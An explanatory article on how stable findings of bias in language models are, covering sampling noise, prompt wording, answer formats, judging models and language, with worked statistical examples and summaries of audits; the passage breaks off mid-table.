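# How stable findings of bias in language models are across prompts and model versions

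## What a bias measurement is and what can change it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies use them to screen résumés, support clinical decisions and analyse legal cases. Researchers have repeatedly tested them for bias, meaning roughly a tendency to favour men over women, one race over another or one political side over its rival. The results can become outdated. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found that racial bias in hiring decisions changed direction between model generations, so an audit of an older model may be wrong about which race a newer one favours.

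The word "bias" has several meanings in this literature. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) reserves "social bias" for unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". A bias finding is a measured, systematic difference in a model's output that depends on a feature such as race, gender or party, stated for a given model, prompt and date. The finding does not establish where the difference comes from or whether it is unjust. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) gives the example of a model that names younger people when asked who adapts more easily to new technology, an answer that may be accurate and still reinforce a stereotype.

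### How a model produces an answer

A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model. Software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

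*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The probability of each word is

p(word) = e^(score/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score/T) over all words),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At T = 1 the probabilities come to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so about one continuation in ten ends with the dog chasing a car. Lowering T to 0.5 raises "cat" to 0.86, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its formula.) At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

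The temperature setting can hide or magnify a bias. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.66 for one job applicant and 0.62 for another with the same qualifications. At temperature 0, both applicants get a "yes" every time, so the difference disappears. At temperature 1, the second applicant gets about four fewer acceptances per hundred tries. If the probabilities are instead 0.51 and 0.49, temperature 0 magnifies the difference, because the first applicant always gets a "yes" and the second never does.

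Sampling noise is the variation between answers when the same model gets the same prompt more than once. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of it, but identical inputs may still produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Gao and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0, which is not possible on GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the model accepts no custom temperature and does not report its token probabilities. Claude models from version 4.7 on also reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

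### How one version gives way to the next

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. In one common technique, people rank alternative answers, and developers train the model towards the kind ranked higher. A bias can enter at either stage, from the text or from the rankings. Developers can redo post-training alone, so two models with the same pre-training may differ in their biases.

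Most people use models such as GPT-5 only through systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Researchers usually send their prompts through a programming interface (API) instead, so their measurements may not match what users of the app see.

Model names also cause confusion. A dated snapshot is a name that a provider ties to one fixed version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic has left out the date since its 4.6 generation, but it promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each name still refers to a single set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Other names can refer to different models over time. OpenAI replaced the model behind "chat-latest" three times between June and October 2026, so an audit of "chat-latest" from May describes a model that the name no longer refers to.

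Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as its successor. Anthropic will remove Claude Opus 4.5 from its own API on January 22, 2027, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the successor. Anthropic acknowledges that one drawback of retiring models is that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their weights, and a researcher who has kept a copy can run the same audit again years later.

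### Paired audits and the numbers they yield

Four kinds of measurement account for most published bias findings. The paired audit is the easiest to interpret. It gives a model two cases that differ in only one feature and compares the answers. Economists developed the method to study human employers, sending them fictitious résumés under different names. Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. Each pair of candidate profiles has the same education, employment history, age and gender, but different names. They prompt the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screening. The name is the identity cue, the detail that indicates to the model which group a person belongs to.

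In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 pairs of profiles, one profile in each pair has a name typical of group A and the other has a name typical of group B.

| The model's answers | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to both applicants | 270 |
| "Yes" to A, "no" to B | 42 |
| "No" to A, "yes" to B | 20 |
| "No" to both applicants | 668 |

Group A received 270 + 42 = 312 acceptances, a rate of 31.2%. Group B received 270 + 20 = 290, a rate of 29.0%. The gap is 31.2 − 29.0 = 2.2 percentage points in favour of A. A journalist could also write that A's acceptance rate was 7.6% higher than B's, since 2.2 is 7.6% of 29.0. Both statements are correct, but the second makes the gap sound worse because its number is more than three times as large.

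Only the 62 pairs with split answers carry information about the gap. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether chance could easily produce a split as uneven as 42 to 20. The test value is (|42 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (42 + 20) = 7.1. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so it is a poor explanation here. With a tenth as many pairs and a split of 4 to 2, the gap would be almost the same, at 2 points, but the test value would fall to 0.17, too low to distinguish a real bias from chance.

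Some answers are amounts, such as a salary or a score, and for these researchers often report Cohen's d:

d = (average for A − average for B) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely a group's values spread around their average. Suppose a model scores five applicants 68, 74, 75, 76 and 82 under A names, and the same applicants 67, 73, 74, 75 and 81 under B names. The averages are 75 and 74. In each group, the squared distances from the average add up to 49 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 49 = 100. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of applicants) gives 25, and the square root of 25 gives a standard deviation of 5. So d = (75 − 74) ÷ 5 = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

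A bias can be completely systematic and still give a small d. In this example, the model takes one point from every applicant in group B, but d is small because the applicants' scores differ by much more than one point. If the researcher had picked applicants with more similar qualifications, so that the standard deviation was 2.5, the same one-point penalty would have given a d of 0.4.

### Questionnaires, stereotype questions and word associations

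Researchers usually measure political bias with an opinion questionnaire. They give the model survey items or statements from a political test, with fixed answers such as "agree" and "disagree". They then code each answer, for example as −1 if it is typical of the left and +1 if it is typical of the right, and take the average. A model with 40 left-typical and 20 right-typical answers scores (20 − 40) ÷ 60 = −0.33. Other researchers compare the answers with those of real survey respondents and report which party's voters the model resembles most. A questionnaire's zero point depends on which items the researcher chose, because it has no built-in standard of comparison like the second profile in a paired audit.

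Stereotype question sets test whether a model fills gaps in a story with prejudice. In a question from BBQ, a widely used set, an Asian man and a Black man arrive at a courthouse, and the model has to choose which of them uses drugs. The story gives no clue, so the right answer is "unknown". Other BBQ questions add the missing facts to test whether the model still follows a stereotype when the facts contradict it. Jeong and colleagues describe the BBQ score, which runs from −100 (every answer against the stereotype) to +100 (every answer in line with it). The researcher takes the share of stereotyped answers among all answers other than "unknown", doubles it, subtracts 1 and multiplies the result by 100. For questions without a clue, the researcher also multiplies by the share of wrong answers.

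Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions that give no clue to the answer. It answers "unknown" to 900 and gives the stereotyped answer to 70 of the other 100. Its score is (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.1 × 100 = 4. A model with the same 70:30 tilt that never answers "unknown" scores 40. A fall from 40 to 4 may therefore mean only that a newer model declines to answer more often. UnQover, another question set, has no "unknown" option, so models cannot decline to choose.

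Word-association tests, the oldest of the four, use the model's internal representations of words. A model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks, for example, whether men's names lie closer to career words and women's names closer to family words. For each name, the researcher subtracts its average similarity to the family words from its average similarity to the career words. The test result is the average difference for the men's names minus the average for the women's names, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This is nearly Cohen's d, except that WEAT takes the standard deviation over all the names together. That keeps the result from going above 2 when the two sets of names are equally large, so the usual labels for d (small, medium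 and large) do not apply.

Association tests on embeddings are the weakest evidence for judging an accusation about what a model wrote. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks measures of generated text as the most reliable, because a bias in embeddings does not always appear in the text a model produces. Outsiders also cannot inspect the embeddings inside most commercial models.

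There is no common way to convert between all these figures. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve datasets whose raw results include gaps in accuracy, gaps in acceptance rates and bias scores. It has to rescale them all to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging them. The combined score ranks models by fairness but does not show which group a model favours.

### Sign, size and form

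A bias finding has three parts that can change independently. The sign is the group or side the bias favours, the size is how much it favours them, and the form is the output in which it appears, such as the decision or the amount. Whether the sign is positive or negative depends on convention. Gao and colleagues subtract the acceptance rate for Black-sounding names from the rate for White-sounding ones, so a positive gap favours White applicants. Subtracting the other way round would make the same gap negative.

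Suppose the model in the invented audit, with its gap of 2.2 points in favour of A, has a successor that accepts both groups equally often but suggests lower salaries for B. The bias still favours A, but it now appears in salaries instead of acceptances. If the successor instead favours B by 2.2 points, the bias is the same size but in the opposite direction. The headline "AI still biased in hiring" would be true in both cases, though the difference matters to an applicant from group B. A single question is therefore seldom enough to show how a bias has changed. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models three hiring questions about identical résumés under different names, starting with how qualified the candidate is.

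### One model, one prompt, one date

A published bias finding holds for one model, one prompt and one date. An accusation of bias usually concerns another model, another prompt and today. When someone cites a 2025 audit of GPT-5 against an answer that GPT-6.1 Sol gave this week, the weight of that audit depends on how much each of the following can move a result:

1. Repetition. The same model, given the same 1,000 pairs again, may split them 38 to 25 instead of 42 to 20.
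2. The wording, answer format and language of the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the variation that appears when a researcher rewords or reformats a question without changing what it asks.
3. The task and the identity cue. Scoring an applicant is a different task from accepting one, and a name is a different cue from a dialect or an explicit label.
4. The person who seems to be asking. A model may adjust its answer to what the conversation suggests about the user.
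5. Changes after the audit. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model whose name and weights are meant to stay the same. In product drift, it replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name.
6. The arrival of a successor, with new training and possibly a new sign, size or form of bias, whether the subject is race, gender or politics.

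## How much results vary when the same question is repeated

A researcher who sends the same 1,000 pairs of job applicants to the same model twice will probably measure a slightly different gap each time. Most of the variation comes from random token sampling, but some remains even at temperature 0.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes prompts from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A model's token scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one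 scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were the same. The change made the server slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test.

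Batching rarely changes any single token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small model when it processed each text alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), all near-ties, and rerunning each text alone changed none. A one-word "yes" or "no" answer is only one token, so batching should matter less in a simple hiring audit than in one where the model reasons at length before deciding.

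### How often decisions change

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change a decision when the prompt stays the same, a rate known as the noise floor. They gave six models 16 invented patient cases, each requiring six yes-or-no decisions, and repeated every case six or ten times at the default settings. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 2.5% of decisions for the most stable model and 23.7% for the least stable. For their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 8.7%. It ranged from 2.2% for intensive care transfers to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Most of the variation came from borderline decisions, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

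At temperature 0, the noise floor fell to zero for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Lowering the temperature is also a poor remedy if the public uses the model at a higher setting, because the audit then measures different behaviour from what the public sees.

Some audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only the patient's race or sex changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this number is hard to interpret. If a model says "yes" with probability p, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). For two patients with different probabilities,

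expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)².

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The noise floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49, and the expected flip rate is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. A bias of ten percentage points raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate no higher than the noise floor is not evidence of fairness. The direction of the flips is more informative, because noise alone should flip as many decisions in one direction as in the other.

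### The standard error and McNemar's test

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the average over many repetitions of the study. For the difference between two rates, each from n separate applicants, it is

SE = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n).

In the invented hiring audit, the model accepted 31.2% of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 29.0% of the 1,000 in group B, a gap of 2.2 points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for this gap. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −1.8 to 6.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the result looks inconclusive.

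This calculation ignores the pairing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference within each pair and calculating the standard error as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of pairs. Here the difference is +1 for 42 pairs, −1 for 20 and 0 for the other 938, so s is 0.248. The standard error falls to 0.8 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 3.7 points. The pairing helps because a strong applicant tends to get a "yes" under either name, so differences in qualifications cancel out.

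McNemar's test assumes that each split pair is equally likely to favour A or B if the names make no difference. With only four split pairs, the test can never give a clear result, because even a 4 to 0 split would occur by chance one time in eight. The test can also miss a bias that favours A in some kinds of job and B in others, since the two may cancel out.

### How many pairs a 2-point gap requires

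The number of pairs needed to detect a gap is roughly

n = (2.80 × s ÷ gap)².

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. If 6.2% of pairs split, as in the invented audit, s is about 0.248 and detecting a 2-point gap requires (2.80 × 0.248 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 1,200 pairs. Detecting a 1-point gap requires about four times as many. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 8,200 applicants in each group to detect a 2-point gap.

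Noisy models require larger audits. The least stable model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested had a noise floor of 23.7%. If that share of pairs split, detecting the same 2-point gap takes about 4,600 pairs.

Repeating the same questions makes a result more precise, but only up to a limit. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. More repetitions can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the researcher's choice of questions.

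### More calls cannot replace more names

The same limit applies to names. A researcher who uses two Black-sounding and two White-sounding names can learn precisely how a model treats those four names. But the conclusion is usually about Black and White applicants in general, and other names might have given a different result.

Suppose a model accepts about 30% of applicants, and its acceptance rates for different names within a group have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the gap in acceptance rates between two groups, in percentage points.

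| Names per group | Calls per group | Error from calls | Error from names | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.65 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

With two names and 10,000 calls per group, chance in the choice of names could easily explain a gap of 2.2 points. The gap looks almost certain if only the error from calls is counted, because it is more than three times that error, but it is less than one standard error when the errors from calls and names are combined. Making a hundred times as many calls barely reduces the combined error, while using 20 names cuts it by more than half.

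The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats answers about the same name as related rather than independent. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, made 248,400 calls about startup founders who differed only in name and university. How much we can learn about founders in general from such calls also depends on the number of different names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

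The way a researcher assigns names to applications can also create a false gap in ratings between groups. In one part of the audit in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), each application appeared with only some of the names. Applications with Black names had an average rating of 2.96, and those with White names averaged 3.39. In the main part, where every application appeared with names from both groups, both averages were 3.18.

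### Many comparisons produce false findings

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the measured one if there is no bias. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of an unbiased model will give a false finding. An audit that compares seven groups with White men makes seven tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, and it rises to 64% with 20 tests.

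The Holm correction sets a stricter threshold by ordering the p-values and requiring the smallest of seven to be below 0.05 ÷ 7 = 0.007, the next below 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.008, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It allows some false findings but is designed to keep them to 5% of all findings, on average. Either correction makes a real bias harder to detect. At the strictest Holm threshold for seven tests, detecting the 2-point gap takes about 1,900 pairs instead of 1,200.

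Comparing only the highest and lowest scores causes a similar problem. In the first draft of *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups was 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt, which they interpreted as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so almost all of the apparent bias was an artefact of the comparison. In the final version, 4 of 34 tests remained significant after correction. All four were in hiring, and White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. With five names per group, the researchers could not tell whether the models were responding to the group or to particular names.

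### The November 2026 audit of pain management

Doctors in the United States give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain treatment than White patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. In its first study, four open-weight models rated the pain in six short cases, such as a patient with a broken thigh bone, from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. Each case had eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, with two names per group.

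The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. It added 50 cases written by a clinician. The commercial models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models from 2025.

Young and Matthews compared every group with White men and found no difference that remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons in each study. In the second study, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. If all the tests were independent and no model had any bias, chance would produce about 69. Because the tests share the same White male patients, 69 is only a rough guide, but 25 is clearly no sign of widespread bias.

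Six differences remained significant after a Holm correction applied separately to each configuration and outcome, and all six favoured Black patients. They came from 5 of the 102 sets of comparisons on the clinician's cases, about as many as chance alone could produce at a 5% error rate, but their shared direction is harder to attribute to chance. The effects on pain ratings were tiny, at less than 0.2 points out of 10.

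The null result is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the clinician's cases, the data ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings. For the decision to offer an opioid, the data could not rule out a difference of up to 16 percentage points in the least certain comparison. The first study could reliably detect differences in strong-opioid recommendations only if they were at least 4 to 14 points, depending on the model and the type of cue, so it would probably have missed a bias the size of the 2.2-point gap in the invented hiring audit.

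Using two names per group prevented a false finding. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other groups scored an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, but if they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

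One proposal is for auditors to use several names per group and compare patients on the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random draws so that both answers use the same ones. When race and sex were stated, Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of runs repeated for the same patient with a new seed. The figure was 19.3% when both the patient and the seed changed, and 5.7% when only the patient changed. Using the same seed showed no benefit in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted one, including all those with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept a seed on the service used for the test.

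Young and Matthews also want auditors to report the noise floor and the smallest detectable effect, and to test each configuration separately. Two copies of Gemma 3, one compressed and run locally and the other run on a commercial server, gave nearly the same pain ratings, but the server copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often.

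## Wording, answer format and language of the prompt

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer, but so can running the same prompt again. A study of prompt sensitivity therefore needs to compare the variation across rewordings with the variation across repeated runs of the same prompt.

### Five ways to ask the same question

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) included that baseline. The study gave eight models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 statements that express stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, religion, disability and other features. The models had to answer yes or no to one of five questions, such as "Do you agree with this statement?", "Is this a statement you agree with?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The questions avoided words such as "true" and "acceptable", which would have turned a question about agreement into one about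 facts or morals. The temperature was set to 0.

The answer changed at least once across the five wordings in 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%). Five wordings give a model more chances to change its answer than three repeated calls do, so the researchers also compared three wordings with three identical calls on 320 of the combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of these with the three wordings and in 6.3% with the identical calls, so more than half of the apparent effect of rewording would have occurred without it.

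The remaining difference of about 4 percentage points is uncertain. Its 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points for these eight models, but −0.5 to 9.0 if they are treated as a sample of models in general. For individual models the difference ranged from −8 to +15 points, though each figure is based on only 40 statements.

The share of stereotypes that a model agreed with varied more across wordings. The gap between its highest and lowest share was 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, 10 for GPT-5.4, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Llama 3 70B. But the ranking of the eight models changed little. Under four of the wordings, at most one of the 28 pairs of models was in a different order from the ranking for all wordings together. Under "Taking the statement as written", four pairs were. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the fewest stereotypes under every wording, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth.

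### Why scores move more than rankings

Gan and colleagues draw on generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for measurements that researchers take under varying conditions. In its terms, a model's score under one wording is a sum:

score = the model's general tendency + the wording's effect on all models + this model's own reaction to the wording + sampling noise.

A ranking compares models under the same wording, so a change in wording that shifts every model's score equally leaves the ranking the same. Two models swap places only if the difference in how they react to the new wording, combined with noise, is larger than the gap between their scores. Here is an invented example with three models and the percentage of stereotypes each agrees with.

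| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Q | 34 | 43 | +9 |
| R | 37 | 42 | +5 |

All three scores rise by at least 5 points, but only Q and R, which started 3 points apart, change places.

A paired audit compares two profiles under the same prompt, so a new wording that shifts both results equally doesn't change the gap between them. If the wording makes a model accept ten more applicants per hundred from each group, for example, a 2.2-point gap stays the same. A political questionnaire lacks this comparison, so the whole shift affects its score. The comparison gives less protection against changes in wording when almost all or almost no applicants are accepted, because a prompt so strict that only 1% of all applicants succeed leaves no room for a 2.2-point gap.

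Rankings become unstable when models react differently to the same change. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open-weight models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer and most now several generations old. They asked BBQ questions in ten formats. Two had no instructions, and the other eight paired each of four instructions with either capital or lowercase letters for the answer options. They took the most probable letter as the answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

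The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers against the stereotype. On gender questions that give no clue to the answer, the difference between a model's highest and lowest score across the ten formats ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 2 7B to 21.8 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with a median of about 7.

Hida and colleagues compared model rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order under two formats minus the share in the opposite order. For questions without a clue to the answer, τ was 0.77 for the two most similar formats and 0.43 for the two least similar. A τ of 0.43 means that about 29% of the pairs changed order. For questions that contain the answer, the lowest value was −0.09, so the ranking under one format did not predict the ranking under the other. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the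 lowest values to 0.53 and 0.51.

Hida and colleagues also checked whether the ten formats moved different models' scores in the same direction. The rank correlation between two models' score changes ranged from −0.64 to 0.73, so a format that raised one model's score could lower another's. When that happens, the format's effect does not cancel out in a comparison of the two models. With 26 models instead of eight, the scores were probably also closer together, which makes it easier for models to change places in the ranking.

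### Fifty-four versions of one prompt

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, varied the prompt more thoroughly. They wrote three phrasings each of the opening line, the answer instructions and the closing line, and arranged the parts in two orders, which gives 54 versions. Because of the cost, they ran all 54 on only some of their open-weight models.

The results varied less across the 54 versions when the model was told to reason step by step than when it was told to answer immediately. With reasoning, the researchers also needed fewer versions for a reliable estimate. But stable results can still be biased. When models had to choose between two options side by side, rather than judge each alone, reasoning usually strengthened their preference for one group or stereotype.

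GPT-OSS 120B is an extreme case. The researchers had it choose between pairs of sentences from Reddit, one supporting a gender stereotype and one contradicting it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values favour the stereotype, it scored 0.00 without reasoning and 0.77 with it, which is equivalent to choosing the stereotype almost nine times out of ten. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks option A would also score 0, and the 0.00 therefore does not prove that the model was impartial without reasoning.

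### Multiple choice, rating scales and free text

Answer formats can change a result even more than wording. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small open-weight models 360 BBQ questions about gender. They presented each question in three formats: multiple choice with the options in all six possible orders, statements to rate on ten different scales, and an open question. They asked each version ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

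In one question, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is scared of failing because maths is too hard. When asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in multiple choice, strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths, and answered "The boy" in free text.

Across all questions, Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. This reversal was larger than any effect of reordering the options or asking for an explanation. But reordering the options did sometimes change the apparent direction of a bias in questions that contain the answer.

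Merzlyakova and colleagues found a similar reversal with 158 questions about gender from US opinion surveys. Of the three models, Mistral gave the answers closest to those of the American public in multiple choice and free text, but the furthest from them on rating scales. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. They acknowledge that larger models may be less sensitive to the format.

Measured bias can also depend on whether the model is allowed to decline to answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer" to BBQ questions about gender that had forced a choice between two people. Their ten main models picked it in 81% to almost 100% of cases. Among the remaining answers, the tilt towards the stereotype shrank by more than 5 points out of 100 in nine of the ten models, though the figures are imprecise for models that rarely chose a person. With the sentences from Reddit,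 the models picked the new option in at most 44% of cases, and the tilt stayed about the same or grew. Marcuzzi and colleagues call the effect of a neutral option marginal, which fits their Reddit results but not their BBQ results.

A model's forced choices in an audit may be a poor guide to how often it would produce stereotypes on its own in conversation. Conversely, a chatbot that avoids stereotypes in free text may still follow them when an employer's software makes it choose between two candidates.

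### Differences that come from the scoring

Some apparent prompt sensitivity arises when researchers score the answers. Free-text answers need more interpretation than multiple-choice ones. Merzlyakova and colleagues used another language model to sort free-text answers into the original options. This classifier labelled refusals, off-topic replies and remarks that the story gives no answer all as "unknown". A model that refuses to discuss gender can therefore get the same score as one that recognises a lack of evidence.

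Rating scales create a different problem because an average can hide extreme ratings. For questions that gave no clue to the answer, the researchers counted the middle of the scale as "unknown" and averaged the other ratings by direction, so opposite ratings could cancel out. A model that always chooses the midpoint would average 0, but so would one that fully endorses the stereotype half of the time and its opposite the other half. All three models tested had averages near 0 on such questions while often giving extreme ratings. Strong disagreement with "the girl is bad at maths" is also ambiguous, because it may express a bias in favour of girls or a refusal to judge without evidence.

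How often a model answers "unknown", which affects its BBQ score, can also vary with the format. In tests by Hida and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B gave this answer to questions that offered no clue at rates that differed by 66 points between formats. Its bias score differed by 15 points, perhaps partly for that reason.

A forced choice can also contradict the reason given for it. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues required the eight models to choose an answer and give a reason, and had three judging models classify the reasons. In 34.2% of 7,959 responses, either the choice or the reason counted as biased, but not both. Most of these (31.2% of all responses) combined a biased choice with an unbiased reason. A researcher who scores only the choices would therefore report far more bias than one who scores only the reasons.

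Differences in scoring do not explain all of the variation. Merzlyakova and colleagues argue that scoring cannot be the only cause of their results, because Mistral's reversal between formats was larger than the differences within any one format. This argument is weak, since the scoring method changed along with the format. *BiAxisBias* provides better evidence. It used five yes-or-no questions and scored them all in the same way, but the models' scores still moved by 5 to 14 points.

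### Typing errors and judging models

Researchers often use a judging model to score free text for bias, and that model may be sensitive to the text's wording. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four judging models on 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. Each model decided whether an answer sided with one of the two people or with neither. The researchers then misspelled about a quarter of the words and repeated the test.

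| Judging model | Verdicts that changed from "neither" to one person | Verdicts that changed from one person to "neither" | Net rise in answers that take a side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 0.2 |

For GPT-5.4, chance could easily explain the difference between 30 and 24. For Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, the errors almost always shifted the verdict in the same direction. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model must take in the whole answer to reach a verdict of "neither", but may need only a single legible fragment to name a person.

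The researchers describe these changes as fabricated bias, but they did not check whether the person named was the one the stereotype would suggest. Their experiment shows that weaker judging models exaggerate how often a text takes sides, but it does not show that they exaggerate prejudice. Chatbots seldom misspell words, so the problem mainly affects studies of text that people typed. It is still a reason to check which judging model produced an old score.

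### The language of the prompt

Translating a question can change a model's political answer. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and climate change. For every combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted each passage into an embedding, trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart, and used it to locate the neutral passages between them. The average location, which they called the neutral point, shows which of its own two sides a model's neutral text resembles more, without labelling either side as left or right.

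The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in these locations came from each source and found that only 12% was systematic. The last column of the table follows from this finding.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
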